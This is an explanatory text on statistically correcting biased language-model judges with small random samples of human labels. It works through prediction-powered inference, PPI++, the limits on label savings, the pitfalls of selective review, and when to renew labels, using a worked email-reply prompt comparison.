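A team can have the judge compare all the replies, have people compare a random sample of them, and use the difference between the judge's and people's results on that sample to correct the judge's total. Angelopoulos and colleagues named this method prediction-powered inference in 2023. Chaganty and colleagues had used nearly the same method in 2018 with automatic metrics that predate language-model judges.

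### Why the judge can't correct itself

Removing the bias without people would be cheaper. Since many judges favour elaborate answers, an obvious idea is to add elaborateness to the Bradley–Terry model and let the model estimate how much it contributes to each win. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this can't work. In such a model, the strength of reply i in the judge's eyes is

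θ_i + c × x_i

where θ_i is the reply's true quality, x_i is 1 for an elaborate reply and 0 for a plain one, and c is the judge's bonus for elaboration. Suppose the elaborate replies win as if they were two points stronger. They could be two points better with no bonus, equally good with a bonus of two, or anything in between, and the judge's verdicts would be the same. On 48 sets of real verdicts, even 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about the split. Software will still print a value for c, but that value depends on a built-in assumption that quality and elaboration are unrelated. The assumption is wrong for the shop if its longer replies are also more complete.

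One remedy is to show the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version and measure how much higher it scores the elaborate one. This works only for a bias that somebody has thought of. The other remedy is to collect a few trusted human labels and check whether a correction brings the judge's ratings closer to them.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that pass-or-fail scores rank systems correctly without human labels if the judge is better than chance and makes each kind of mistake equally often for every system. With three or more score levels, these conditions aren't enough in general. A judge that overrates one prompt's style breaks the second condition, and the shop can find that out only by having people read some of the replies.

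### Correcting a win rate

Suppose a judge compares the replies of prompts A and B to 1,000 emails and prefers A's on 580 of them. That is 58%, plus or minus 3 points, which looks conclusive on its own. The shop then picks 100 of the emails at random and has people compare the same pairs of replies.

| | People prefer A | People prefer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers A | 39 | 21 | 60 |
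| Judge prefers B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 49 | 51 | 100 |

The corrected win rate is

judge's average on all items + average of (human − judge) on the labelled items

Here that is 58% + (49% − 60%), or 47%. The margin of error is about 11 points, and nearly all of it comes from the correction, because 31 disagreements in 100 emails give only a rough estimate of the judge's bias.

The corrected estimate no longer shows the lead found by the judge. But the 100 human votes alone would have given 49% plus or minus 10 points, so adding the judge's other 900 verdicts made the estimate slightly less precise.

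The shop can't just subtract 11 points and keep the judge's margin of 3. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against this shortcut because it ignores the uncertainty in the correction. It would give the shop a range of 44% to 50%, and the shop might conclude that B is better.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, an older method from medical testing, uses how often the judge agreed with people, which was on 39 of the 49 emails where they chose A (80%) and 30 of the 51 where they chose B (59%). From these rates, it calculates that a true win rate of 44% would produce the judge's 58%. The margin of error is nearly 25 points because the calculation divides by 0.80 + 0.59 − 1, or about 0.38, which magnifies sampling errors. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the prediction-powered estimate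 has the smaller variance in large samples.

### How much weight the judge deserves

The plain correction takes each verdict at face value. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, w:

human average on the labelled items + w × (judge's average on the unlabelled items − judge's average on the labelled items)

With n labelled and N unlabelled items, the plain correction is equivalent to using a weight of N/(N + n), here 0.9. The table of votes shows that this is too high. People chose A on 65% of the emails where the judge chose A and on 25% of those where it chose B. A human vote for A is therefore 40 percentage points more likely when the judge chooses A, rather than 100. The best weight is 0.40 × 0.9, or 0.36.

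The judge gave A 57.8% of the 900 unlabelled emails, so the new estimate is 49% + 0.36 × (57.8% − 60%), or about 48%, plus or minus 9 points. This is slightly better than the human votes alone. A convenient way to express the gain is the number of effective labels, meaning how many human votes would be equally precise without a judge:

effective labels = n / (1 − r² × N/(N + n))

Here r is the item-by-item correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the example r² is about 0.15, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as 116 human labels alone. At the 57 cents per label estimated earlier, the extra 16 would cost $9. Running the judge in both orders on 1,000 emails costs about $1 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $16 with Claude Opus 5.5, so the shop would do better to buy the extra labels than to use Opus.

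The next table shows what 100 labels are worth with better judges. The agreement column assumes that the two prompts are evenly matched.

| r² | Agreement with people | Worth with 900 judge verdicts | Worth with unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 69% | 116 | 118 |
| 0.2 | 72% | 122 | 125 |
| 0.4 | 82% | 156 | 167 |
| 0.6 | 89% | 217 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 95% | 357 | 500 |

Arawjo's paper presents evalstats, a free Python package that makes these corrections, and draws two rules of thumb from simulations. A judge is worth using when r² is at least 0.4, where the gain was equivalent to having 1.57 times as many human labels on average and 1.36 times as many at the lowest. A judge with an r² below 0.2 is too poor to use, because the gain can be almost zero.

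These thresholds are sensible, but they don't account for prices. To detect a 60% win rate, the shop would need 196 human votes without a judge, about 128 with a judge whose r² is 0.4, and about 172 with the judge in the example. The two judges would save $39 and $14, before subtracting their own cost. With expert votes at $5 each, the savings would be $340 and $120, and even the weaker judge would save more than it costs.

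Adding more judge verdicts stops improving precision quite early. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) combined 30 human-labelled search queries with 60,000 judged by Claude 3 Sonnet. This reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would give without the judge. Judging the 60,000 queries cost $946, but judging 3,000 would have given nearly the same precision for about a twentieth of the price.

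### Good at ranking, poor at correcting

Many judges that rank well would fail Arawjo's test. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had eight open models judge contests between 55 chatbots. The resulting rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.87 to 0.98, but kappa on single contests was only 0.15 to 0.23. Even with ties excluded, the judges agreed with people 72% to 78% of the time, which would mean an r² of about 0.2 to 0.3 for evenly matched competitors.

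A judge can rank prompts well even if it predicts individual votes poorly, because random errors largely cancel out in a ranking. But the correction doesn't assume that the judge's average is right, so it reduces the number of human votes needed substantially only if the judge predicts individual votes well. A team whose judge is good only at ranking can either trust that ranking unchecked or pay for almost as many human votes as it would need without the judge.

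Kargi and Salinas offer a way around this for chatbots. They measured how far the judges' ratings differed from human ratings on chatbots that people had already ranked, then used those errors to put a range around a new chatbot's rating without collecting human votes on it. A shop would need dozens of prompts with reliable human rankings to do the same.

### Why high agreement isn't enough

Researchers often check a judge against a small human sample, report a high agreement statistic, and then run significance tests on the judge's raw scores. Arawjo simulated this practice with many kinds of biased judge. For scores on a five-point scale, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". The rate of false findings fell to the intended 5% only when agreement passed 0.99. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa did lower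 the risk, but about 37% of tests could still produce false findings at a kappa of 0.81.

Agreement rises as a judge's random errors shrink. With less noise, a significance test can detect smaller differences, including those caused by the judge's slight bias toward one of the prompts.

Arawjo also demonstrates a false finding with real data. He tested whether writing quality differed by topic in 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Six language models scored every essay, and the average of their scores was the judge's score. On 30 randomly chosen essays per topic, the judge's scores agreed with the average of two trained raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which counts as "substantial". A test on the judge's scores found a clear difference between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly.

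The trained raters had in fact scored all 860 essays, and their scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those about distance learning by 0.06. After correction with the 120 labelled essays, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of labelled essays, and both the corrected test and a test using only the human labels produced a false finding in 3.7% of them. The uncorrected test doesn't use the labels, so it gives the same wrong answer every time.

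Arawjo's demonstration shows that such errors can occur even with random sampling, two raters per essay and a panel of six judges. It doesn't show how often they occur in practice, because Arawjo chose these topics for their almost equal true averages.

A biased judge can also miss a real improvement. In a simulated example, a developer adds plain-writing rules to a prompt and compares it with the old version on 60 transcripts, using a judge biased toward length. The new prompt is truly 1.5 points better out of 25, but the judge scores it 0.08 points lower. Correcting the scores with 15 human labels per version gives an estimated improvement of 1.43 points, with a range of 0.53 to 2.32. Over repeated draws, correction with 15 labels revealed the improvement only about 63% of the time.

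### When a judge can save at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how many human labels any such correction can save. If the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds, r² is at most 0.5. The judge can then at most double the value of the human labels, however many verdicts it gives. The proof also assumes that scores are binary, that the team draws the labelled items at random, and that the estimate is unbiased (right on average over many samples).

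Suppose 90 of every 100 replies from a prompt follow the refund policy, and a judge agrees with the staff's verdict on 88. If the judge catches all ten bad replies but wrongly fails 12 good ones, r² is 0.39, and 100 staff labels used with the judge are worth at most 165 without it. If it passes nine of the ten bad replies and wrongly fails three good ones, agreement is still 88%, but r² is 0.01 and the judge adds almost nothing. Agreement alone is therefore not enough to work out how many staff labels the judge saves or how biased its pass rate is. At 88% agreement, that rate could be up to 12 points too high or too low.

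A strong competitor creates the same problem in pairwise comparisons. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) describes human votes on chatbots in which one GPT-4 version won 76% of its 5,360 contests, and reports that an LLM judge agreed with people on 68% of votes. A judge that always picked that GPT-4 version would have agreed with people on 76% of its contests while providing no information.

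The limit often doesn't apply to the choice between two close prompts. In the worked example, A's win rate is 49% and the judge agrees with people on 69% of emails, so the limit's condition isn't met. Without the limit, a judge that agreed with people on more than about 85% of emails could more than double the effective number of human labels, but the judge in the example is far too inaccurate to do so.

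Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on exam questions and on chatbot comparisons. The possible gain stayed below a factor of two, often far below, except when the strongest models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. All these models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on how new the models are. Whether judging is easier than doing the task can change, however. Checking a reply against a written refund policy is probably easier than writing a good reply, so a current judge may well be more accurate than the prompts it checks.

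### Drawing the labelled sample

The correction works only if the labelled emails represent the rest, so the shop has to pick them at random from the same 1,000. If staff label the emails that look most interesting, the judge's errors on those will be a poor guide to its errors on the others. When a team compares several prompts on the same emails, people should label the same subset for every prompt.

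The shop also needs separate emails for improving the judge. If it reads the disagreements on the 100 labelled emails and adjusts the judge's instructions to fix them, the judge will do better on those emails than on the other 900, and a correction based on them will be too small. Arawjo compares even informal adjustments of this kind to cheating.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition, with a minimum of 15, because the correction can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels. Samples of this size are large enough for the statistics to work properly, but the estimates are still imprecise. For example, 30 votes comparing A with B leave a margin of error of 18 percentage points.

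If the judge matches people on all 30 items in a small labelled sample, the formula treats it as flawless and gives far too narrow a range. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items per condition, one with an error in each direction, and saying so in the report.

The correction also treats the human labels as the truth, so it passes on any weakness the raters have for confident or flattering replies.

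Because the bias depends on the outputs, each pair of prompts needs its own correction. With six prompts, 100 labels for each of the 15 pairs would cost $857. Kargi and Salinas cite work that corrects the Bradley–Terry strengths themselves, which lets a team spread fewer labels over all the pairs but requires assuming a single scale.

Divekar reports a case where a small sample seems to have been enough. A search team at Amazon had three versions of its system, 8,400 judgements by a language model and 100 human labels that took experts two hours. The judge's scores alone couldn't separate the versions. The corrected scores ranked them, and a live A/B test confirmed the ranking, with the winner raising daily sales by about 4%. This is rare evidence from outside the laboratory, but it covers one case with only three versions, and Divekar doesn't report whether the 100 labels alone would have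 given the same ranking.

### Asking people only about doubtful cases

One alternative to labelling random emails, many of which are easy, is to accept the judge's clear verdicts and send people only the doubtful ones, such as pairs where the verdict flips with the order of the replies. Disagreement between several judges can also help identify doubtful pairs. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, found that even weak judges were worth keeping on a panel for this reason. When a statistical model learned from labelled data how much to trust each judge, full panels gave better probabilities than the five most accurate judges alone. This required at least 175 labelled pairs, more than many prompt rankings have.

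Selective review goes wrong when the judge is confidently mistaken. Suppose the judge's verdict flips on 200 of the shop's 1,000 emails.

| | Emails | Judge prefers A | People would prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable verdicts | 800 | 480 | 400 |
| Verdicts that flip | 200 | 100 (ties split evenly) | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 580 | 490 |

If people settle the 200 doubtful emails and the judge's verdicts stand for the rest, A gets 480 + 90 wins, or 57%, when the true figure is 49%. People have done twice as much work as in the random sample but removed almost none of the bias, because most of the bias is in the stable verdicts that nobody checked.

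The simple correction fails here too, because it assumes that the judge is as biased on the clear cases as on the doubtful ones. On the 200 doubtful emails, people give A 45% and the judge gives it 50%, so the formula lowers the judge's 58% to 53%. Dorner and colleagues similarly point out that a judge that abstains when unsure introduces another bias if it abstains more often on some systems' outputs than on others'.

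The shop can still label a larger share of the doubtful cases if it samples at random from both groups. It corrects each group's estimate separately, then weights the results by group size. In the example, the stable group comes to 50% and the doubtful group to 45%, and 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 45% gives the true 49%. In practice, sampling error will make these estimates less precise, and the saving is usually modest. But people do see some of the judge's confident errors, and reading those is the quickest way to learn what the judge gets wrong.

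### People during the search or only at the end

People can also step in while software is still writing new prompts. In *A Toolbox for Improving Evolutionary Prompt Search* (Grießhaber, Kimmich and colleagues, 2025), people read the rewritten prompts after each step and, if any are unclear or wrong, improve the instructions and examples that the software uses to write the next ones. This can stop a bad idea early, but it doesn't correct the scores, which in that system come from up to 200 examples with known answers. If the shop used the same method with a biased judge, a sensible-looking prompt could still win because of that bias.

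Correcting the scores during the search would deal with that problem, but it requires new labels in every round, because each round produces new replies. Reusing one set of labelled emails for all the rounds would tune the prompts to those emails. A reasonable compromise is to label a small sample every few rounds to check whether the judge has drifted from people, and to keep a fresh sample for the end. Thirty labels are enough to detect a drift of 30 points, but not a drift of ten.

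Having people rank only the finalists is simpler and uses every label to choose among them, but it can't recover a good prompt that the judge has eliminated. The shop could correct the judge's scores for all six prompts if it suspects a strong bias, or have people choose between two finalists if it mainly wants to save money.

### When to renew the labels

A correction describes one judge's errors on one set of outputs. If the judge overrates prompt A by 11 points against B because A's replies are warm and long, that number can't be used to correct the score of a new prompt with short replies. What the shop has to redo depends on what has changed.

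| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| A new or edited prompt | Judge verdicts and human labels for every pair that includes it |
| A new target model | All replies, verdicts and labels |
| A new judge or new judge instructions | All judge verdicts, and the labels too if they helped choose or tune the judge |
| A different mix of emails | A new random sample, with verdicts and labels |

Human votes on the replies can still be used when the judge changes. If the shop saves the 1,000 pairs of replies, it can run a new judge on all of them and recompute the correction from the old 100 votes. It can't keep the old correction, since the new judge may err in the other direction. Kargi and Salinas cite a chatbot benchmark on which Gemini 2.5 wins 79% of its comparisons under one judge and 49% under another.

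A provider may also update or withdraw a judge without notice. Rerunning the judge on a few dozen saved pairs each week costs pennies and needs no human raters. If many more verdicts change than usual, the judge has probably changed.

A change in the emails is the hardest to notice. Kleinkop et al. tested judges that rated customer conversations with an online shop. The judge models stayed the same, but after 214 conversations the researchers abruptly changed the mix of good and bad ones. The software had been tuning one judge's scoring rubric along the way. That judge's error was 58% lower than the untuned version's just before the change and 12% higher just after it. With further tuning, it was 25% lower by the end.

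Retuning whenever recent errors grew worked better than retuning on a fixed schedule. With the most responsive setting, which looked at the last 20 conversations, the same tuning method's average error was 0.47 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. But every conversation in the experiment came with an immediate human score. In practice, a team would have to pay for those scores and would need a new correction after each retuning. It could label ten random pairs a week and pool the latest hundred, as long as the prompts and models stay the same. If the judge's error seems to have changed in the newest weeks, the team should drop the older labels, even though the margin of error will be wider until it collects more.
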